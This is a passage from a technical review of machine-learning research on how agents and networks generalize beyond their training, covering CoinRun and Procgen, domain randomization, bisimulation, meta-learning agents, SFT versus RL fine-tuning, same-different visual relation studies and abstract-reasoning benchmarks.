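Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety a game-playing agent needs in training. In their game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set of levels and test them on others. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with the PPO algorithm, regardless of how many levels it trained on. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with the small network common in Atari research and by agents with the larger IMPALA network.

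| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA network, training levels | IMPALA network, new levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

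With 100 training levels, agents with the small network and agents with the IMPALA network both completed almost every level they had practised and failed a third of the new ones. With 4,000 levels, the IMPALA agents did far better than the others. A better network seems to help only when the training is varied enough. This may partly explain why IMPALA agents trained on a single version of an Atari game still did badly when the game changed.

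CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, much as in Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

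These curves don't isolate the effect of appearance, because Procgen levels can differ in layout, appearance and starting positions all at once (*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2023). Agents can need many training levels to handle new layouts alone. In a maze game with very simple graphics, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents solved 68.1% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes and 97.7% after training on 64,000. These agents also had to remember where they had been, which may have made it harder to generalize.

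The test levels also came from the same generator as the training levels, so a score of 98% means that an agent can handle new combinations of the generator's scenery and obstacles. It doesn't measure how the agent would perform if the coin were blue.

CoinRun and OpenLock are different tasks, so we can't use CoinRun's curve to predict how many training rooms the OpenLock agents would have needed, but the curve suggests that six was very few.

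### How much the training has to vary

Domain randomization applies the same idea to robots. Designers train a robot in simulation while randomly changing features such as colours, textures and lighting, hoping the real world will look like one more variation. The network can then work in a real scene that doesn't match any simulated one, as long as it has learned to ignore the differences.

The earlier example of the paddle and the cloud shows why the range of variation matters. The network there moves the paddle by (k₁ + c × k₂)s, where k₁ is its weight on the ball and k₂ its weight on the cloud. Suppose that c, which sets how the cloud moves with the ball, varies around an average of 1 with variance v. The network's average squared error is then proportional to

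(k₁ + k₂ − 1)² + v × k₂²

The first term is zero whenever the two weights add up to 1. The second is zero only when the network ignores the cloud. Any variation therefore makes k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0 the only perfect solution, but gradient descent approaches it slowly when the variation is small. With v = 0.01, the network stops relying on the cloud about 400 times more slowly than it learns to catch balls in training. If the cloud is equally likely to move in either direction (c = 1 or −1), the error becomes (k₁ − 1)² + k₂², and the network learns to ignore the cloud as quickly as it learns to follow the ball.

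A robot might learn very little about colour from a simulation with slightly different shades of grey, even over a long training run. Wide variation works faster, but the designer has to know what to vary.

### Image augmentation

Image augmentation alters the pictures the agent receives, so designers don't have to build new environments. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of each picture with random colours, a method they say closely resembles domain randomization. Agents trained this way on 500 levels performed better on new ones. Two standard techniques, penalizing large weights and batch normalization (which rescales activations during training), also helped. Combining all three worked only slightly better than using any one of them, so they may have been correcting much the same problem.

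Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these techniques, although these agents trained for 512 million steps. Random actions change which situations the agent gets into but not how they look. Much of the difficulty with new levels therefore probably came from unfamiliar situations rather than unfamiliar images.

Augmentation also requires the designer to choose changes that don't alter the correct action. In the two-lever room, mirroring the picture would make the left lever appear on the right, so training that still treated "push left" as correct would teach the agent to push the wrong lever. Randomly recolouring the levers in OpenLock would also be a mistake, because the difference between grey and white is the only visible sign of which levers work.

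### Bisimulation

A learner can instead use rewards and transitions to work out which differences between pictures matter. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to next states that are themselves bisimilar. To measure how far two states x and y are from this, researchers use the distance

d(x, y) = max over a of [|r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ × W(x, y, a)]

Here r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later differences count for less. W is the smallest average distance we can get by pairing the states that follow x with those that follow y after action a. If each action has only one possible result, W is the distance between the two next states.

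For example, a room might have one lever and a door, with two states, locked and unlocked. Pushing the lever unlocks the door. Opening the unlocked door earns a reward of 1 and locks it again, while trying to open the locked door does nothing. Let γ be 0.8.

- Pushing the lever earns nothing in either state and leaves the door unlocked in both, so it contributes a distance of 0.
- Trying the door earns 0 in one state and 1 in the other, and leaves the door locked in both. It contributes 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.

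The distance between locked and unlocked is the larger of these, which is 1. If the room can be painted grey or green, the grey locked room and the green locked room earn the same rewards, and each action takes them to states that again differ only in colour. The distance between two states that differ only in colour is therefore at most 0.8 times the largest such distance, so all these distances must be zero. If a network learns to place its activations at these distances, it will encode the grey and green versions of each state identically and keep the locked and unlocked states apart.

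This is the encoding we want, but the network has to learn the distances from experience. The method doesn't guarantee that a network that has never trained in a green room will encode green correctly. It also needs rewards. If the network has never opened the door, every reward it has received is zero, so it estimates every distance as zero and nothing trains it to distinguish locked from unlocked. This would be a serious problem in OpenLock, where random button-pressing opens the door in fewer than one attempt in a thousand.

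### When the picture doesn't contain the answer

Neither augmentation nor bisimulation can reveal which object has which role when the image doesn't show it. For example, the two-lever room looks the same under either wiring, and augmentation can only change the image.

Bisimulation distinguishes the two wirings as hidden states. The sequence left, right, door earns a reward of 1 on the third action in one room and nothing in the other, so with γ = 0.8 the two starting states are 0.8² = 0.64 apart. But the network receives the same picture in both cases, so it produces the same encoding, and the distance between the two encodings is always zero.

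*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces environments that show the difference. Heavier blocks can push lighter ones, but not the other way round. In one version, darker blocks are heavier, so an agent that has learned the rule should be able to judge the weight of a block in a new shade by looking at it. In the other version, colour has no systematic relation to weight, so however the agent encodes the image, it has to push a block of a new colour against others to find out where it ranks by weight.

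To use the result, the agent also needs a memory, and training that teaches it to use that memory.

### Learning to adapt

MAML, the meta-learning method that did badly on OpenLock, adapts to a new task by changing its weights. Other agents also train on many related tasks, but they adapt to a new task through memory while their weights stay fixed. If such an agent gets several attempts in each of many two-lever rooms with random wirings, it will earn the most reward by experimenting and remembering the result, so ordinary reward can teach it to experiment without anyone telling it that hidden roles exist.

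In practice this can fail, as Wang, King and colleagues (2021) found in *Alchemy*, a 3D game in which an agent dips stones into coloured potions to make them more valuable and then drops them into a cauldron. Each potion has a partner with the opposite effect. The potions' effects and the stones' values depend on one of 167,424 "chemistries", which changes between episodes but stays the same for the ten rounds within each. A good player would work out the chemistry in the first round and use it in the other nine.

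Wang and colleagues compared two agents with an ideal observer, a program that tracks every chemistry consistent with what it has seen. They also tested a simple program that uses potions at random until a stone reaches its maximum value. The ideal observer scored 284.4 and the random program 145.7. After more than four million training episodes, the better agent, VMPO, scored 156.2, which is 8% of the way from the random program to the ideal observer. The other agent scored 140.2.

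VMPO's memory was a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. It scored only 155.4 even in a version that replaced the pictures with a list of features, so the difficulty of seeing or moving in three dimensions doesn't fully explain its poor score. Its actions usually revealed enough to identify the chemistry, but it used as many potions in the last round as in the first, so it evidently didn't use that information.

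The agent did much better when the researchers also trained it to report how many stones and potions of each type were present. Its score in the list version came close to the ideal observer's, even though it received no extra information during the test. The network was therefore capable of learning to use the chemistry, but reward alone had not been enough to teach it. The OpenLock results call for similar caution, because a network that fails under one training objective may still succeed under another.

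### DeepMind's adaptive agent

Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reported much better results with an agent called AdA. It trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A task can have hidden rules, for example that a yellow sphere and a black cube are replaced by a purple cube when they come close together. AdA sees the world through a first-person camera and gets several tries at each task. Its memory carries over from one try to the next, and its weights stay fixed during testing.

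The team tested AdA on hand-designed tasks that it had not trained on. AdA explored to discover the hidden rules, then improved its solution over later tries. The team reports that AdA adapted about as quickly as trained human players.

AdA and VMPO both used Transformer-XL, a version of the transformer, so that kind of memory can't explain the difference in their results. AdA's tasks were far more varied, and an automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. It also used a different learning algorithm and, early in training, imitated a smaller agent that had already learned some of the tasks. The AdA team found that memory, curriculum, and the size and complexity of the range of tasks all affected how well AdA adapted. The two studies differed in so many ways that it's still hard to say which of these would have let the Alchemy agents succeed.

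Wang and colleagues compared their agents with an ideal observer, whereas the AdA team compared theirs with people. In OpenLock, even trained people needed several times as many attempts as an ideal solver would, so an agent could match people and still be far from ideal. Nevertheless, AdA shows that a neural network can learn to discover hidden rules without a built-in list of possible ones.

The agent's new tasks took place in the same simulated world as its training, with objects and rules built from the same basic elements, so its success doesn't show how well it would handle unfamiliar images. An agent that can discover what a yellow sphere does might still fail to recognize a sphere drawn in a different style.

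### Learning to experiment by imitation

An agent may not even need to experiment during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to copy an expert's actions. Each episode had five variables, A to E, which affected one another in a new pattern. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change.

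In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the network in episodes where D was the main influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

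The network received each variable in a fixed place in its input and had a separate action for each one, much as the OpenLock agents did for levers. Its design did not specify that what it learned about A and B might also apply to D and E. It learned this from data, but every episode was new and the episodes covered many different causal patterns. The OpenLock agents had neither this variety nor a memory.

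A second test had ten variables. Only five mattered in each episode, and a cue indicated which five. The network learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and leave the others alone, even when those five had never appeared together in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations in words helped the network learn a task with images. A language model, Chinchilla, could use similar strategies after reading a few examples with explanations and reasoning. In all these cases the learner had good examples of how to experiment, so the results show that a network can apply such a strategy to new causal structures, but not that it would have come up with the strategy itself.

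### Copying answers or earning rewards

Developers often train language and vision-language models further for a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers and receives a reward when they are correct. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using Llama-3.2-Vision, a vision-language model with 11 billion parameters.

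In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The researchers trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones. The other task was to follow directions through city streets, with training routes in New York and test routes in cities around the world. The researchers also changed the rules in each task and described the new rules in the prompt. Jacks, queens and kings had all been worth 10 but became 11, 12 and 13, and the model had to give directions as "left" or "right" instead of "north" or "west".

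| Change between training and test | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New York to other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

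The numbers are percentages, and those for direction words count individual steps, not whole routes. RL improved performance in every test, while SFT made it worse. The model could already follow the new directions in 80.8% of steps, but further training with SFT on the old ones reduced this to 1.3%.

The red-card test is the purest change of appearance, but it is also the least fair to SFT. Chu and colleagues couldn't get SFT to work well even on the cards used in training, despite ten more experiments with different settings. As SFT continued, the model became worse at reading the cards. The researchers suspect that it mostly learned to copy the long arithmetic and learned too little from the few words that named the cards. Its low score with red cards may therefore reflect poor learning of the game as much as a failure to transfer.

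RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. When the researchers tried RL on the base model without any SFT, every run failed because the model's rambling answers made it impossible to assign rewards. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore the model's ability to handle new rules.

### Is imitation really the problem?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributed much of the failure with new rules to training on prompts that never changed. They trained models to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then renamed the commands and explained the new names in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of puzzles a Qwen model solved.

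| Training | Original commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, answers only, varied command names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, with reasoning, varied command names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| RL after a supervised start | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

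A model trained with ordinary SFT failed completely when the commands had new names. But it solved 93% of the puzzles when the researchers gave it a prompt with numbered commands and still accepted the old words, without saying so in the prompt. The model could still play but wasn't using the instructions. They had been the same in every training example, so it had never needed to learn to use them. The Atari agents had a similar problem with the colour of the ball.

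Giving the commands random names in each training example solved this. It didn't help with larger puzzles, but training on worked reasoning as well as answers did. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning.

These results weaken the claim that SFT can only memorize, but they don't show that RL is unnecessary, because Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model already trained with RL on the same tasks. They also chose which version of each model to report by its average score across these tests, so all the results are somewhat better than they would be on fresh tests.

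The amount of training data also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that RL used eight attempted solutions to each mathematics problem, while SFT usually gets one. When they gave SFT the same total number of solutions, about 138,000, it did as well as RL on other kinds of reasoning, and it did better than RL when 90% of the solutions came from a model trained with RL and 10% from a larger model. The bigger sets of solutions included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which seemed to help with new tasks.

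Other researchers accept that SFT usually generalizes less well than RL and try to improve it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data for vision-language models. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) changes the training objective to reduce the influence of examples to which the model assigns very low probability.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues used pictures, so their results don't explain why RL did better with red cards and new cities. Chu and colleagues' result is still good evidence that the choice of training method can affect how well a model handles a new appearance. But they tested only one model on two tasks, and SFT might have done much better if it had been trained on cards in many colours.

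### Repainting, rewiring and changing the rules

Varied training, augmentation and bisimulation can all help a skill survive a change of appearance, such as repainting the two-lever room, if the training included similar changes. RL may also help more than imitation, judging by the red-card results.

If the room is rewired so that the other lever comes first, an agent needs memory and training in many rooms with different wirings. It could learn from reward in those rooms, as AdA did, or by watching an expert experiment, as in Lampinen and colleagues' study. If the prompt says which lever now comes first, training with varied instructions is enough. Lin and colleagues did essentially this with the names of the commands.

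The same two studies suggest that this kind of practice can also prepare an agent for new rules, such as a room where either lever unlocks the door. But the old sequence still works in that room, so an agent that pursues only the reward has no incentive to look for a shorter sequence unless its training has taught it to keep experimenting after it succeeds.

When appearance and roles change together, difficulty with one can make the other harder to handle. In the list version of Alchemy, giving the agent the chemistry raised its score almost to that of the ideal observer. In the 3D version, the same information helped much less until Wang and colleagues also gave the agent a list of the objects in front of it. Without that list, the agent couldn't connect the information about what the potions did to its visual input.

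## Can networks learn a visual relation apart from the objects that show it?

Whether two objects are the same does not depend on what either one looks like by itself. Two identical triangles are "same", and so are two identical scribbles. Matthew Ricci, who tested networks on this problem in 2018, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it is the simplest question about an image that has nothing to do with the image's features. It is also much simpler than a lock or a video game, because nothing moves and there are no actions to choose. If a network can learn any structure apart from its appearance, it should be able to learn this one easily.

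To test this, researchers train a network to recognize a relation between shapes of one kind, then test it on shapes of another kind. The first studies suggested that networks couldn't transfer the relation to new shapes, but later studies found some that could. Part of the disagreement is about how different the new shapes have to be.

### Small convolutional networks

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, a rule divides simple line drawings into two classes. With a million training images per puzzle, the networks learned many of the rules about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the others. They did worse on all the rules about sameness, sometimes barely better than guessing. People had needed about six examples to learn the puzzle that was hardest for the networks.

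The puzzles also looked different from one another, so Kim and colleagues designed a fairer comparison. They placed two small squares of random pixels in each image and used the same images for two tasks: deciding whether the squares were side by side or one above the other, and deciding whether they were identical. Networks learned the position task almost at once. On the sameness task, more than half of the training runs never got beyond chance when the image was more than 60 pixels wide, even after 20 million images.

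Enlarging the squares did not hurt the networks' performance. A three-by-three square has 512 possible patterns and a seven-by-seven square has more than 500 trillion, so a network memorizing patterns should have struggled with the larger squares. Kim and colleagues suspect that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one image patch from another at a fixed distance and direction. If the result is zero, the patches match. Such a filter works for any pattern, but only at that distance and direction. By calculation, two four-by-four squares can have about 6,300 relative positions in a 60-pixel image and about 62,000 in a 180-pixel one.

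Kim and colleagues call this rote memorization, but by their account the networks memorized the squares' possible positions, not their appearance. With the largest squares, hardly any pattern can have appeared twice in training, so a network that scored above chance must have been comparing patterns that were new to it. It had learned the relation apart from the objects' appearance, though not apart from their arrangement, at least for objects made in the same way.

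In another of their experiments, a relation network, which compares every pair of locations in an image, failed more clearly. It trained on 11 of 12 possible objects, which came in six colours and two shapes. If the missing object was a cyan square, the training images still included cyan circles and green squares. The network reached about 90% accuracy in training but stayed at chance on the missing object. However, it could do well in training by memorizing only 11 kinds of "same" pair, without learning anything more general. The OpenLock agents had a similar problem with their six rooms.

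When Kim and colleagues fed each square into a separate copy of a convolutional network, learning to tell whether the squares were the same became easy at every image size. They concluded that networks need a way to pick out objects, such as attention, before they can compare them.

Network size was also part of the problem. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, learned the same-different task without any extra mechanism. They tested it on new drawings, but these came from the same procedure as the training drawings.

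### New styles of drawing

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained ResNet-50 on 28,000 of the original line drawings and tested it on nine new styles. They measured the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen "same" image a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. This measure doesn't penalize a network for setting its cut-off between "same" and "different" in the wrong place.

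| Style of the test drawings | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Thicker lines, scrambled polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Shapes filled with black | 0.7 or less | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Randomly coloured outlines | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |
| Arrows, bent lines | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |

Both networks scored above 0.9 on new drawings in the original style. The result for coloured outlines is the most damaging because those shapes were irregular polygons, which both networks handled well in black. As with the red ball in Breakout, changing the colour alone lowered performance on a task that didn't involve colour.

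The results for the arrows and bent lines are harder to interpret. In the original drawings, "different" meant two unrelated random shapes, which a rough comparison can tell apart. Two "different" arrows have the same parts, with the heads turned round. A network that compares shapes only roughly would classify them as "same", so these styles test how finely it compares shapes as well as whether it can apply the relation to unfamiliar drawings.

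More varied training helped. When Puebla and Bowers trained the relation network on nine of the ten styles, it scored 0.8 or more on the tenth, except when the tenth was arrows or bent lines. They then trained networks on all ten styles and tested them on four more. The scores were acceptable for rectangles but poor for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles, mainly because the networks classified different objects as the same. These networks had also learned to judge whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one, and they did this almost perfectly in all four new styles. The networks could evidently locate the objects in the unfamiliar drawings, so they failed specifically at comparing them.

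Giving the networks the two objects separately raised their performance on connected squares from poor to excellent, but they still generalized unevenly.

Puebla thought convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, according to an article in Nautilus. Funke agreed that his networks had not generalized the concept but warned against concluding that no convolutional network could. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) supports her caution. It reports that architectures that generalize poorly after ordinary training succeed with meta-learning, the approach behind MAML.

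### Large pretrained transformers

By then, other researchers had found a standard network that could recognize the relation across very different image styles. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023). A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches, and its attention mechanism lets each patch, from the first layer on, use information from any other patch. A convolutional network can compare distant parts of an image only in its deeper layers.

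The best results came from networks pretrained with CLIP, which trains them to match images with their captions, here using 400 million pairs. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned each network on 6,400 images in one style and tested it on unfamiliar objects in all four styles. The table shows the CLIP vision transformer's median accuracy over five training runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographs |
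|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

When fine-tuned on black squiggles, the transformer could judge almost perfectly whether two objects in photographs were the same, but when fine-tuned on photographs, it was at chance on squiggles. Colour and texture are usually enough to tell two photographed objects apart, while squiggles differ only in shape. The transformer fine-tuned on photographs had still learned a relation that applied to new objects, but it had probably learned the wrong one, which was having the same colour and texture.

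In a further test that supports this explanation, Tartaglini and colleagues showed transformers pairs of objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes. A CLIP transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as "same", compared with 2% for one fine-tuned on plain grey silhouettes. In the coloured training images, "different" objects had always differed in shape, texture and colour, so the transformer never had to learn which of these mattered.

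The squiggle result also held up fairly well outside flat drawings. The researchers made realistic images of 3D objects on a table, turning each object at random and showing it from several angles, so that even identical objects differed pixel by pixel. Without further training, CLIP transformers reached a median accuracy of 80 to 90% on these images, which filters that subtract one patch of pixels from another could not easily have done.

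It is less clear how much of this success comes from training on squiggles. Before any fine-tuning, a linear classifier trained on the CLIP transformer's activations could already distinguish same from different with 80 to 100% accuracy, depending on the style. The pretraining images probably included many photographs and drawings, and Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that captions containing phrases like "two of" may have helped. Fine-tuning may therefore have trained the transformer more to output the same-different comparison than to compute it. Without pretraining, both kinds of network stayed at chance on squiggles.

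In one of the five runs, the transformer fine-tuned on squiggles generalized much less well, which the medians don't show. The four styles also didn't include arrows or bent lines, so these results don't show how well the transformer would handle objects that have the same parts in a different arrangement.

### Inside a transformer that compares objects

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how such transformers make the comparison in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They examined the activations of vision transformers fine-tuned on simple objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. Some learned to judge whether two objects were the same. Others learned a harder task, which children under six struggle with. They saw two pairs and had to answer "same" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "different" if only one did. Transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 scored at least 97%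 on both tasks.

In the first half of the CLIP transformer's layers, patches mostly drew information from other patches of the same object. Around the sixth layer, they began to draw on the other object. When shown two pairs of objects, the transformer combined information first within each object, then within each pair, and then between the pairs. Nobody had designed it to follow this order, and some other pretrained transformers didn't.

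To find out what the early layers encode, Lepori and colleagues swapped parts of the activations between images. Suppose an image shows a red square and a blue square. They replace the part of the blue square's activations that encodes colour with the corresponding part from a red object in another image. If the transformer now answers "same", that part controls colour, and replacing it did not affect shape. These swaps worked for both colour and shape in the early layers, which suggests that the transformer encoded the two properties separately.

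They then tested whether the comparison depended on the particular colours and shapes used in training. They took pairs of objects that differed only in colour and inserted the same invented colour into both, which should change the answer to "same". This worked well when they made the invented colour's encoding, a list of numbers, by adding two familiar encodings, and less well when they blended two. It seldom worked when they drew each number separately from the range of familiar values, and it never worked with random numbers. The transformer had not memorized a list of objects, but it could compare only encodings somewhat like those it already used, whereas a fully abstract comparison would work on any two lists of numbers.

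The task with two pairs allowed a more direct test, because the transformer has to classify each pair as "same" or "different" before it can compare the two pairs. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict "same" or "different" from a pair's activations. The probe also gave them a direction in activation space for each answer. When they added the "different" direction to a matching pair's activations at the fifth layer, the transformer treated the pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect.

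The transformer must therefore use the encoding at that layer. In deeper layers the probe still worked, but adding the direction no longer reliably changed the answer.

Lepori and colleagues also tried to train the same abilities without pretraining. A transformer trained from scratch to judge single pairs, with each shape appearing in only a few colours, reached 76.5% on new images. Adding a training objective that rewarded separate encodings of colour and shape raised this to 94.6%. A different objective, which encouraged comparison within objects first and between them later, raised it from 76.5% to 93.9%. On the task with two pairs, neither objective helped much alone, but together they raised accuracy from chance to 94.1%. Accuracy was 77.4% on combinations of shape and colour that had not appeared in training. A transformer can therefore fail because it encodes the objects badly or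 because it doesn't compare them properly.

### Passing on only the similarities

The relational bottleneck makes it harder for a network to rely on the objects' appearance. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, use the term for a family of architectures that pass on relations between objects while withholding the objects themselves. In a simple version, the network encodes each object i as a list of numbers xᵢ and passes on only the products

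rᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ

To calculate one, we multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. For lists of length 1, the product is 1 if the lists are identical and smaller if they differ. Suppose a network sees three objects, of which the first and third are identical:

| | Familiar objects | New objects | Objects that look alike |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Object 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
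| Object 2 | (0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Object 3 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| r₁₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| r₁₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r₂₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The familiar and new objects have different encodings but the same products. Later layers receive only these three numbers, so they can't store what the objects look like. If they have learned to output "the first and third match" for the familiar objects, they must give the same output for the new ones.

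The last column shows a weakness. If "different" objects in training always had a product near 0, the network might set its cut-off at 0.5 and classify all three objects as the same. Puebla and Bowers' networks made this kind of mistake, though they had no such bottleneck. The bottleneck also passes on errors from the layers that encode the picture, which might give two identical objects different lists because of the lighting.

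Appearance can matter too. In OpenLock, the products would show that the levers come in two colours, but not that the grey ones work, so the player would have to relearn that in every room.

*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2020) applies the idea to pictures that arrive one at a time. Its Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) stores encodings of pictures in one column of its memory and labels written by a control network in the other. When a picture arrives, the ESBN compares it with the stored pictures. The control network receives the labels of the best matches and a measure of how well they match, but never the encodings. Like the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, the ESBN keeps structure and content apart but learns the rule itself from examples.

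The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a task of completing a pattern of pictures, where guessing would score about 25%. The researchers held some of the 100 pictures out of training and used them for the test.

| Network | None held out | 50 held out | 85 held out | 95 held out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 |
| Transformer | 75.5 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 38.6 |
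| LSTM | 93.8 | 89.3 | 73.7 | 24.8 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 94.6 | 90.1 | 82.2 | 25.0 |
| ESBN, normalized | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Transformer, normalized | 98.3 | 97.1 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| LSTM, normalized | 98.9 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 62.5 |

After training on only five pictures, the ESBN solved 95.2% of the puzzles with new pictures. An LSTM, which is a recurrent network, and a Neural Turing Machine, which adds an external memory to one, did no better than chance. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) attributes the ESBN's success to its divided memory, because the Neural Turing Machine, which stores everything together, did only slightly better than an LSTM in the paper's tests.

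But the special architecture looks less essential in the lower rows of the table, where the networks used normalization. This means rescaling each feature relative to the other pictures in the same puzzle, which removes some of what is peculiar to each picture but keeps the differences between pictures. With normalization, the transformer and the LSTM both solved about 92% of puzzles with new pictures after training on 15 pictures. They fell far behind the special architecture only when trained on five.

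Puebla and Bowers point out that the ESBN receives each object as a separate image, so it never has to find the objects in a scene. According to *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the ESBN also failed to learn another set of same-different images, and its perfect generalization on the original images came from a shortcut in that dataset. The bottleneck can stop a rule from depending on particular objects, but the network still has to learn encodings in which identical objects match and different ones don't.

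### The same puzzle as text and as images

Vision-language models accept both text and images, so researchers can give them the same abstract puzzle in two forms. Xiang and colleagues did this with OpenLock. ConceptARC covers a wider range of concepts, including "inside and outside", "top and bottom" and "same and different". Each of its 480 tasks shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people, 52% for a program that had won a competition on similar puzzles, and 25% for GPT-4.

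In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested three newer models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with and without access to Python. They also asked the models to state the rule in words, and people judged whether each stated rule was correct and whether it expressed the intended concept. The stated rules matter because a model can get the right answer from a wrong rule. If the task is to keep the top object, and that object happens to be red in every grid, "keep the red object" gives the same answer.

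When the grids were given as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on such accidental features more often than people's did. When the grids were given as images, accuracy fell sharply. The models still stated the intended rule in a substantial share of these tasks, but often couldn't apply it correctly to the new grid. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract when the puzzles were text and understated it when they were images.

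The comparison of rules has weaknesses too. A model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer. The human rules came from an earlier study that collected them only for correctly solved tasks, so they don't show what people were thinking when they got a task wrong.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, looked for the cause of such gaps inside vision-language models. They paired image tasks with matching text tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture and counting the words in a list, and identified the parts of the network that carry out each task, called its circuit. The circuits for text and images had few parts in common, although they did broadly similar work. The encodings of an image came to resemble those of the matching text only in late layers, when little of the computation remained. When they copied these late encodings back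 into earlier layers, the models did better on the image tasks.

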